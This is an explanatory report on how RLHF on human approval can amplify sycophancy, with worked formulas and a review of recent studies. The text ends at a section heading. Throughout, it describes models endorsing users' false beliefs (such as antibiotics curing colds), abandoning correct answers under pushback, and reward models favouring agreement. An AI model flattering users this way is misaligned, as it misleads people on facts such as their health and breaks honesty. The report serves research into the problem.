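# Why training a model on human approval can reward flattery instead of truth when nobody independent can judge

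## How human ratings train a model, and what counts as flattery

Flattery in AI systems, which researchers usually call sycophancy, is the tendency of an assistant to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true. An assistant may endorse a mistaken claim, drop a correct answer because the user objected, or praise mediocre work. The cause most often suspected is a training method in which people compare a model's answers and developers then tune the model to produce the kind that people prefer. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers, and 88.7% agreed that this kind of training is the primary cause, though this is expert opinion rather than a demonstration. Whether they are right depends on how the method works and what counts as flattery.

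Suppose a user writes that she has had a cold for three days and will take some leftover amoxicillin because she believes antibiotics clear a cold faster. She is wrong, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The model produces two answers. Answer A praises her for acting early and explains how to space the doses. Answer B sympathises, tells her that the antibiotic will do nothing for a cold, and suggests rest and fluids. A rater, a person who compares answers to produce training data, reads both and chooses one. The rater may know no medicine, be in a hurry, or have taken antibiotics for a cold himself.

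### From a click to a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many thousands of such clicks to change how a model answers. It begins with a base model, a network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. A base model does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of Meta's open models. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied the right name, then continued with an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers address this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on questions paired with good answers until it answers reliably.

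Next, a rater sees two or more answers to each prompt and picks the better one. Who the raters are varies by dataset. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, the users who asked the questions vote on the answers. Community Alignment, a third dataset, used annotators in five countries to capture differences in values. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared the three in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and suspect that each set-up puts people into a different role. If so, the recorded preferences depend partly on how they were collected, not only on the answers being compared.

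Nobody can put a person behind every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second network to stand in for the raters. This reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests, which sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

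The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A gap of zero predicts an even split. A gap of 0.5 predicts that 62% of raters choose the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

Fitting means searching for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the rater chose. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about the cold and 62 of them pick the agreeing one. If the network is free to fit this pair on its own, the loss is lowest when the agreeing answer scores $\ln(62/38)$, or about 0.49, higher than the correction. If 62 raters had picked the correction instead, it would have scored higher by the same amount. Whether antibiotics cure colds affects the calculation only through the raters' choices.

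*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. Its score reflects whatever features of an answer the raters responded to on the prompts the developers sampled. Many different scoring rules fit those ratings equally well but can give different scores on other prompts.

In the last step the developers tune the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without a brake, this could carry the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores. So the objective charges for distance:

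$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which this stage of training began. The constant $\beta$ determines how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

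If the policy can take any shape, this trade has an exact solution. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to one. In the cold example, if the reference model was equally likely to agree and to correct, and the agreeing answer's reward is 0.5 higher, the tuned policy agrees 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$, which matches the raters' own preference rate, and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution but move the policy in the same direction. Optimisation pressure is how hard training or selection pushes the policy towards high-reward answers. When it is high, a slight bias in the ratings can become a fixed habit.

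Best-of-N selection is a cruder way to apply the same pressure without retraining the policy. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. If only one sampled answer in ten agrees with the user about antibiotics, but the reward model scores agreeing answers above all others, best-of-16 returns an agreeing answer 81% of the time. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert reports successful runs of this method with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

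The recipe in this form goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Companies now use other methods as well. Lambert describes RLHF's current role as shaping style and preferences that are hard to specify exactly. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, handles problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Other models often supply the comparisons in place of people, and some algorithms adjust the policy directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. Replies to a worried question about a cold are usually trained on preferences, because no program is available to check them.

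### Correctness, human rating and proxy

This report distinguishes three quantities. *Correctness* is whether the answer is true. The *human rating* is what a rater chooses or scores. The *learned proxy* is the number the reward model returns, and in the pipeline above it is the only one of the three that reaches the policy directly.

Correctness, human ratings and the reward model's scores can diverge in two places. The first is between correctness and ratings. Answer B is correct, but raters may still prefer answer A, and better-informed raters might close that gap. The second is between ratings and the reward model's score, which is a proxy for them. Suppose raters prefer the correction, 62 to 38. The reward model may still score answer A higher because its training data contained few medical prompts and a great many where the longer or more cheerful reply won (a bias towards length is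 a known problem). The policy learns to agree in both cases, and they look alike from the outside, but replacing the raters would not help in the second case because they already preferred the correct answer.

### What counts as flattery

Flattery, also called *sycophancy*, means endorsing a user's claim, choice or self-image because doing so pleases them, when correction or doubt is warranted.

"Because it pleases" refers to a cause, not a motive. Dictionary definitions do include a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collected five sets of them, and insincerity and the hope of gain recur throughout. Such a motive is hard to observe in a language model, and Ye and colleagues note that recent research has largely set it aside. We can instead ask whether the model's endorsement depends on the user's view. Suppose the woman with the cold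 had written that antibiotics are useless against it. If the model would have agreed with that too, its answer depended on her opinion rather than on the pharmacology.

Someone has to judge when a case calls for correction or doubt. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose counting an answer as sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a description of herself; the answer moves towards that cue; and the answer loses factual grounding, scrutiny of a premise or a necessary caveat as a result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ignore causes and count every case in which a model validates something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Their approach is easier to score, but it also counts some plain ignorance as flattery.

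Politeness is different from sycophancy because it is a matter of tone, and answer B can be as kind as answer A. Still, the two seem to occur together in practice. Ye and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic. Developers who train a model for one therefore have good reason to watch for the other.

Warranted agreement is agreement that the facts or the user's legitimate preference support. If the user had written that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, "yes, exactly" would have been the right reply, even if it pleased her. To avoid counting such replies as flattery, Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each user claim before they judge the response to it. Their labels are valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable.

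A model can also be wrong without flattering anyone. It may give the wrong dose because its training text had the dose wrong, and it would give the same dose to a user who believed otherwise. Repeating a common misconception is the same kind of error on a larger scale. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which would say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it imitated people who write such things.

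Flattery requires a user with a view the model can endorse. If someone with no view asks which of two drugs is safer and gets a false answer with convincing detail, that answer is a persuasive falsehood, not flattery. Researchers have tested for persuasive falsehoods directly, and they may well be the more dangerous failure. Indifference to truth, which researchers have also studied separately, is broader still. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. A system that produces statements this way will flatter users when that benefits the speaker, but will contradict them just as readily when that sells the product.

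The same authors supply the distinction between truthfulness and honesty. In their notation, for every statement $S$:

$$\text{Truthful: } \mathrm{states}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{true}(S)$$
$$\text{Honest: } \mathrm{states}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{believes}(S)$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \mathrm{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{true}(S)$$

An honest system is therefore truthful only when its beliefs are true. Evans and colleagues prefer to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because checking it requires no theory of what a model believes. They also worry that if training rewards a falsehood and punishes dishonesty, a system could meet both demands by believing the falsehood.

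Flattery such as Answer A may contradict what the model would tell a neutral enquirer, or it may reflect a change that training has made to whatever passes for the model's belief. Flattery doesn't even require a false sentence. A model could reply, "It's good that you're looking after yourself early. Many people keep some amoxicillin at home, and regular spacing of the doses matters." Each clause is defensible, but the user still goes off to take her antibiotics. Under Evans and colleagues' definitions, this reply would be truthful in the narrow sense, which only forbids stating falsehoods, but not in the broad sense, which also forbids misleading people with true statements.

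### Hard cases

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, counts it as sycophancy when a model corrects a wrong answer after the user rightly objects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) explains that the benchmark calls a change "progressive" when it ends in a correct answer and "regressive" when it ends in an error. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), sycophantic behaviour appeared in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. By the definition above, only that 14.7% can be flattery. But a model that accepted a good objection may have done so only because somebody objected, in which case it would accept a bad one too. A single reply can't show whether this happened, so a test also has to give the model a matched bad objection.

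*The question is a matter of taste.* Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. No fact decides which is better, so if a user prefers the first and the model calls it a fine choice, there is no error to correct. This changes when the user wants an assessment. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models gave more favourable feedback once users said that the work was their own. Knowing who wrote a poem doesn't change its quality, so if the assessment changes with that knowledge, at least one version is wrong, and the user's feelings are the likely reason.

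*The user is an expert.* Suppose a doctor tells the model that her patient, who has a cold, has also developed a bacterial sinus infection. Her opinion is evidence. If the description alone makes her diagnosis 30% likely, and doctors in her position judge such cases correctly nine times in ten whether or not the infection is present, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 3 to 7 by nine. That gives 27 to 7, or about 79%, so the evidence now supports agreeing with her. A model is flattering the user if it shifts further than this, or shifts just as far for someone whose opinion is less reliable. Atwell and colleagues formalised sycophancy along these lines in 2025, as excessive updating towards the user's view, and tests built on the idea now exist. Ye and colleagues point out that it is difficult to say what the rational baseline should be. The model must also allow for the fact that a user who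 claims a medical degree in a prompt may not have one.

Human ratings can teach a model falsehoods without any flattery when the user and the rater share the same mistake. Doctors once widely taught that stress caused stomach ulcers, but a bacterium turned out to cause most of them. If a chatbot in 1975 had agreed with a user who blamed her ulcer on stress, a rater who believed the same thing would have approved. The answer would have been false, but it would not have been flattery if the model would have said the same to a user who suspected an infection. The reward model would still have learned to score the answer highly, since nobody involved was in a position to object. Eliminating flattery would not fix this problem.

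### A word with many meanings

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that studies of sycophancy measure different things and overlook human perception. They sort the existing tests into five kinds: putting a persona into the prompt, challenging the model with "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing an image with text that contradicts it, and having a second language model do the judging. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic, and the only one that employed crowdworkers had them assess overall performance. A model that changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" might be brittle rather than sycophantic, and researchers cannot tell which from the test. When perception has not been measured, Batzner and colleagues recommend the terms "agreeableness bias" or "response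 alignment" instead of "sycophancy".

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) had already made a similar complaint about inconsistency, calling the research conceptually fragmented, and Ye and colleagues have since quantified the problem. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 dealt with models openly giving in on checkable claims, and only one dealt with models quietly deferring to a user's supposed abilities. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. For example, Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social validation and framing.

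The experts in their survey also disagreed about what counts as sycophancy. Although 94.3% agreed that it is a significant problem, their ratings of 24 specific behaviours diverged so much that the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would be perfect. The average over all 106 experts was very stable, with a reliability of 0.960. So experts share a sense of which behaviours are more sycophantic than others, but agree little about where sycophancy begins. Much of the disagreement concerns behaviour towards the user as a person. Experts recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but rated deference through tone or softened feedback close to neutral.

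Some studies of sycophancy now include the human judgments that earlier work was criticized for leaving out. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people across three samples read conversations and rate the chatbot, and developed an eight-item scale with three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested replies that validate the user to five different degrees. Perceived sycophancy rose with each level, as intended, while trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) checked both its assistants' outputs and how participants perceived them, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tests the same four versions of an assistant on published benchmarks and with users.

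The strict two-part definition helps distinguish flattery from inconsistency. A study has shown flattery only if the model's endorsement follows the user's view and the case called for correction. A study that establishes less, such as one showing only that models change their answers under pressure, should be described as showing agreement or instability.

Unlike Batzner and colleagues' definition, this one does not require anyone to notice the flattery. A person who has just heard that she is right to take the amoxicillin will have trouble spotting it, which is a large part of why it is harmful. Perception scales also measure things other than flattery. Two of the items in Rehani and colleagues' scale are support for the user's viewpoint and enthusiasm about the conversation, and a cheerful reply to a user who happens to be right would score high on both. How people perceive flattery strongly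 affects whether raters will mark it down, but not whether it occurred.

A standard this strict requires someone to know when a correction is due. Often people can agree on this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three of their own team label 299 replies, and their automated grader matched the majority label on 275. But the three labellers settled their labels after discussing the cases where they disagreed. People can also agree and be wrong, as three well-read people in 1975 would have been about the cause of ulcers.

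## The argument from human approval to flattery

The suspicion that human ratings breed flattery does not depend on vain or careless raters. It rests on four premises:

1. A rater whom developers tell to reward truth rewards what seems true, or at least acceptable, to that rater.
2. On some prompts where the user is wrong, this judgement leans towards the answer that agrees with the user.
3. The model that enters preference training sometimes produces the agreeing answer.
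4. Optimisation raises the share of whatever scores higher.

If all four premises hold, training increases agreement with mistaken users on those prompts. This does not establish how many such prompts there are. It also compares a model only with its own earlier state, so it could be true even of a model that often flattered users before anyone rated its answers. Much of the current disagreement is about a stronger claim, that most flattery comes from preference training, which the four premises do not establish.

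### What seems true to the rater

Nobody can follow the instruction "pick the true answer" directly. The rater comparing the two replies about antibiotics judges them by what he already believes, what he can look up in the time he has, and how sure each one sounds. Urging him to care more about truth may make him work harder, but he still has only his own judgement to rely on.

The first premise alone doesn't show that training on approval rewards flattery. An examiner who marks a medical paper also rewards what seems true to her, but medical exams don't select for falsehood, because her beliefs about the syllabus are mostly right. Random error doesn't favour agreement either. Suppose 80% of raters see that the correction about the cold is right and choose it, so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 1.39. If half of the raters click at random instead, the correction still wins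 65% of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.62. More random clicking shrinks the lead further but never reverses it.

The premise matters because it allows for errors that are not random. A rater may dislike a reply because it is wrong or because it is uncomfortable to read, and the rating is the same either way. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) proposes, only as a candidate mechanism, that the two kinds of displeasure are mixed together in a single reward.

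*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide what a system should produce. If raters have authority over how blunt an assistant should be, they make no mistake in preferring the gentler reply, but that authority doesn't extend to whether amoxicillin cures a cold. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for the raters in each. A single click on "better answer" combines these dimensions, so a preference about manner can enter the reward as if it were a judgement about the facts.

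### Where the judgement leans towards the user

Random rating errors do not turn a preference for truth into a preference for flattery, so the argument needs raters whose errors favour the user's views. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues narrow that finding. In the three datasets they compared, ties were common, and the largest margins in favour of validating answers often occurred when validation was warranted. Raters may simply like warranted agreement, in which case their ratings are not at fault.

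The premise still holds because it only concerns some prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find local pressure towards agreement, whose sign and size depend on whether the claim is valid, the subject and how the developers collected the ratings. Warranted agreement could also do harm indirectly. If most users in the training data are right about most things, a reward model that learns to favour agreement will predict the ratings well. It might then score agreement highly for the woman with the amoxicillin, and that error would come from the reward model rather than the raters.

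### What the model does before anyone rates it

Preference training reweights answers that a model already gives. If the model never told anyone that antibiotics cure colds, training could not reward it for saying so. The relevant frequency is how often the model says this after a user has stated that she believes it. A capable model that knows viruses cause colds, and answers correctly when asked neutrally, may still agree with her.

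Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from five open model families. They gave each checkpoint multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence changed its answer probabilities. Every raw base model already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable.

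The habit of dropping a correct answer when challenged mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, abandoning a fifth or fewer at almost every level of confidence. The released models abandoned more than half of those in which they had little confidence. In the model families whose intermediate versions were public, this weakness was already present after instruction tuning. So both habits are available by the time preference training starts, which is all the third premise requires.

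Yao and colleagues think the difference between these behaviours explains much of an older disagreement, in which two groups of researchers were measuring different things. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Researchers who tested whether assistants stand by their answers found that the problem grew with training.

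### How optimisation enlarges a small advantage

The last premise is where the mathematics comes in. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, first take the reward as given and ask what optimisation does with it. Their starting point is the exact solution from the previous section, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. It is easier to follow with $k = 1/\beta$ as the optimisation strength, so that a larger $k$ means harder training:

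$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model, which Shapira and colleagues call the base policy, though it is not a raw text predictor. The divisor $Z_k$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over the reference model's answers.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. At strength 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.72$. Agreement then has a weight of $0.30 \times 2.72 \approx 0.82$ against 0.70 for correction, so the model agrees 54% of the time. At strength 4, the factor is 7.39 and the model agrees 76% of the time.

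| Optimisation strength $k$ | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

Real answers don't come with only two scores. To cover the general case, let $A$ equal 1 when an answer endorses the user's false view and 0 when it does not. The average of $A$ after training is the average of $A e^{kr}$ under the starting model, divided by $Z_k$. Subtract the original average of $A$ and the difference turns out to be a covariance:

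$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\, e^{k r}\right)}{Z_k} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_k}$$

In the last expression, $p$ is the original share of agreeing answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{kr}$ among agreeing answers and corrections. Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. In the example at strength 2, the formula gives $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 / 1.52 \approx 0.24$, which matches the rise from 30% to 54%.

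A confident model is partly protected because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model almost always corrects the user. At strength 4, the reward that lifts 30% to 76% lifts 1% only to 7%. This protection wears off under harder training, as the bottom row of the table shows. It also depends on the model staying confident when somebody objects. Yao and colleagues found that firmly held answers withstood a wrong suggestion within a single prompt. But when the user named a wrong answer after the model had replied, every instruction-tuned or later version of one model, OLMo-2, abandoned all of its firmest correct answers. For such a prompt, $p$ is close to 1, however sure the model was beforehand.

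For weak optimisation the condition becomes simpler. When $k$ is small, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, and the change in agreement is approximately

$$k\,p(1-p) \times (\text{mean reward of agreeing answers} - \text{mean reward of corrections}).$$

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. If it is positive, a small enough amount of optimisation raises agreement. At $k = 0.1$ in the running example, the approximation gives a rise of 1.05 percentage points, and the exact figure is 1.06.

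Under strong optimisation, averages become unreliable, because $e^{kr}$ grows so fast that a few extreme scores can outweigh everything else. Suppose the 30% model's agreeing answers still score 0.5, and its corrections score 0 except for one in a hundred that is so well put that it scores 2. The tilt still favours agreement by 0.48. Agreement rises to 43% at strength 2 but falls to 9% at strength 4, where the rare excellent corrections outweigh all the other answers. The reverse can also happen. If corrections score more on average but a few flattering answers score highest of all, mild training can reduce flattery and harder training can bring it back. So the claim that optimisation raises the share of whatever scores higher does not always hold when "higher" means a higher average.

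Best-of-N selection needs no idealised optimum, and there the theorem describes the actual sampling procedure. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. Then the change in agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\, U^{\,N-1}\right).$$

With $N = 16$, an answer at the 95th percentile of reward becomes about seven times as likely as before, while an answer at the median becomes about two thousand times less likely. Only the ranking matters, not the margin between rewards. Whether the model shifts toward truth or flattery depends on which kind of answer is more common among those with the highest reward.

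### Why a majority of raters does not settle it

All of this took the reward as given. To find where a tilt comes from, Shapira and colleagues turn to the raters' comparisons, and in particular to *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her. For each such pair they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over the answers the starting model would give:

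$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\!\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is the response that agrees with the user and $y_0$ is the one that corrects them. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, $B$ equals the reward tilt exactly.

$B$ can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer the agreeing answer to an ordinary correction, but one correction in ten is so clear and kind that 99 in 100 choose it over the agreeing answer. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed comparisons, yet $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about $-0.09$. Training at strength 1 takes the model that began at 30% agreement down to 4%.

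If the groups are swapped, ordinary agreeing answers lose 40 to 60, but one agreeing answer in ten is so charming that 99 raters in 100 pick it. Raters now prefer the correction in 54% of mixed comparisons, yet training at strength 1 raises agreement from 30% to 82%. A majority preference for agreement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for training to make agreement more common.

In Shapira and colleagues' proof, the exceptions come from agreeing answers that raters almost always reject. These answers pull the average score for agreeing below the average for correcting, but that difference determines whether training reduces agreement only when optimisation is weak. Stronger optimisation soon makes the rejected answers rare, and the ordinary agreeing answers become dominant because they still score higher than the corrections.

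Actual raters may not follow the formula. They can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which $B$ is $+0.32$ but the fitted reward has a tilt of $-0.07$. They also show that any $B$ above 0.22 still guarantees a positive tilt if every true and predicted preference on mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average.

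### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models in use have such a tilt. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", about whether muscle can turn into fat), and in others the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with three public reward models. These models had about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and all had learned from human comparisons.

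On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user's error than to answers that corrected it, though on most prompts they favoured the correction. They favoured agreement slightly more in response to direct challenges than to tentative suggestions. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

The researchers then checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to a different model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one. The result is informative mainly because a tilt measured on one model's answers carried over to another model's, since a scorer that favours agreeing answers is almost certain to select them. A version of the Llama model that had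 gone through full reinforcement learning also agreed with mistaken users more often than its instruction-tuned parent, which is consistent with the theory.

The main weakness is that the 128 answers came from a model instructed either to support the user's position and never correct it, or to put accuracy first. The two kinds of answer may therefore also differ in warmth, length or confidence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no mistake to correct. In one of the three they picked at random to illustrate the scores, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

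The theorems assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and, except for best-of-N, a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Developers have neither, and a reward model trained on limited data can acquire biases that no rater had. Under the theorems' assumptions, the same paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification. $A$ includes any endorsement of a false view, even an error the model would have made whatever the user believed, so it is a little broader than flattery.

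### Does preference training raise flattery in practice?

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the argument comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). The study tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after every major stage of training on three benchmarks: giving up correct answers, echoing opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the instruction-tuned model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one.

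Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, report something similar on a larger scale, from 741 checkpoints in 30 model lineages. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, had a user push back, and recorded how often the model switched its verdict. In most lineages, the model already tended to switch before any post-training. The switching rate typically changed by about 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

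These results don't contradict the theorems, which predict that flattery rises only where the reward tilts towards agreement and falls where it tilts away. They do count against preference training as the main source of flattery, at least in these open models. But a small change in the overall rate can hide large changes on individual prompts, which are what the argument is about. Huang and Cai found that post-training largely determines which questions a released model gives way on. In Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own preference-stage checkpoint to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling model built from the same base removed only 19%.

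It is also unclear how much human approval shaped the training data in these experiments. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that for nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a tiny model wrote every rejected one. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest, and a GPT model also judged Tülu 3's pairs. Human preferences may still have had an earlier influence, because commercial models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the instruction-tuning data. Yang and colleagues say that they cannot trace this influence. They found that one large set of human preferences scored lower than the models' own training data on the internal direction they associate with flattery, which is weak evidence against the idea that human approval rewards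 flattery.

Blank and colleagues also tested Shapira and colleagues' account directly. In their test, OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers under pushback before the preference stage and 32% after it. (Yang and colleagues, using different questions and harsher pushback, found a rise of only about three points at the same stage.) If Shapira and colleagues' account explained the 20-point rise, the preferred answers should have agreed with users more often than the rejected ones, but 5.9% of preferred answers agreed, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

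The source of the answers did predict the increase. The large model that supplied the preferred answers gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny model that supplied the rejected ones, and the student learned this difference from texts that showed no sign of it. When the labels were reversed, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the student gave way only 0.6% of the time. A training signal can therefore favour giving way to users even when no rater, human or artificial, favoured agreement. Biased raters can also cause this, but a model's flattery does not show that its raters were biased.

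### Flattering the user and flattering the rater

So far "agreement" has meant agreement with the user, but the rater gives the reward, and in many datasets the rater is someone else. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes biases that come from the rater's own state from sycophancy proper, which concerns how an answer relates to the belief in the prompt. The distinction matters because the policy has access to the prompt but not to the rater.

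Shapira and colleagues describe two ways a rater might favour the user's error. He may not share the user's belief but still find the agreeing answer more supportive or face-saving. Or he may share the belief and pick the answer that matches his own opinion. They call the second *self-agreement*, and it works quite differently depending on who does the rating.

Suppose 30% of people believe that antibiotics cure colds, and each rater picks the answer that fits his own belief nine times in ten. If strangers rate the replies to the woman with the amoxicillin, the answer that agrees with her wins 34% of the time ($0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1$), which tilts the reward against it by 0.66 in log-odds. When another user writes that antibiotics are useless for colds, the same strangers favour the answer that agrees with her. The reward model therefore learns that antibiotics don't cure colds.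 If each user instead rates the replies to her own prompt, both women choose the agreeing answer nine times in ten, and the reward tilts towards agreement by 2.2 in both cases. The reward model can learn from these ratings to side with whoever is asking.

If 70% of people held the false belief, training on strangers' ratings would reward the model for stating it to every user, including the one who knows it is false. The model would then contradict a user who was right in order to flatter its raters.

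This reasoning underlies what Shapira and colleagues call the author-coupling conjecture, that reward models and policies should be more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the answers. The conjecture depends on self-agreement being a large part of the bias. If raters mostly reward kindness towards the user, people who didn't write the prompts will do so too, and separating the roles will help much less.

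Their experiment did not vary who did the rating, so it did not test the conjecture. In Chatbot Arena, one of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, visitors vote on answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of this. The best-known case that fits the conjecture is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to their own prompts. But OpenAI also said that the new signal had weakened other reward models that used to hold flattery in check, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from users rating their own conversations. A cleaner comparison would be to have the people who wrote the prompts and a group of strangers rate the same answers, then train a separate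 reward model on each group's ratings.

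## Whether human raters prefer agreement to correction

The argument depends on raters making errors that favour the user on at least some prompts. Researchers have mostly looked for such errors in comparisons that developers had already collected to train assistants. The findings have become more qualified since 2023, mainly because a later study checked whether the user was right before counting agreement as a fault.

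### The first studies

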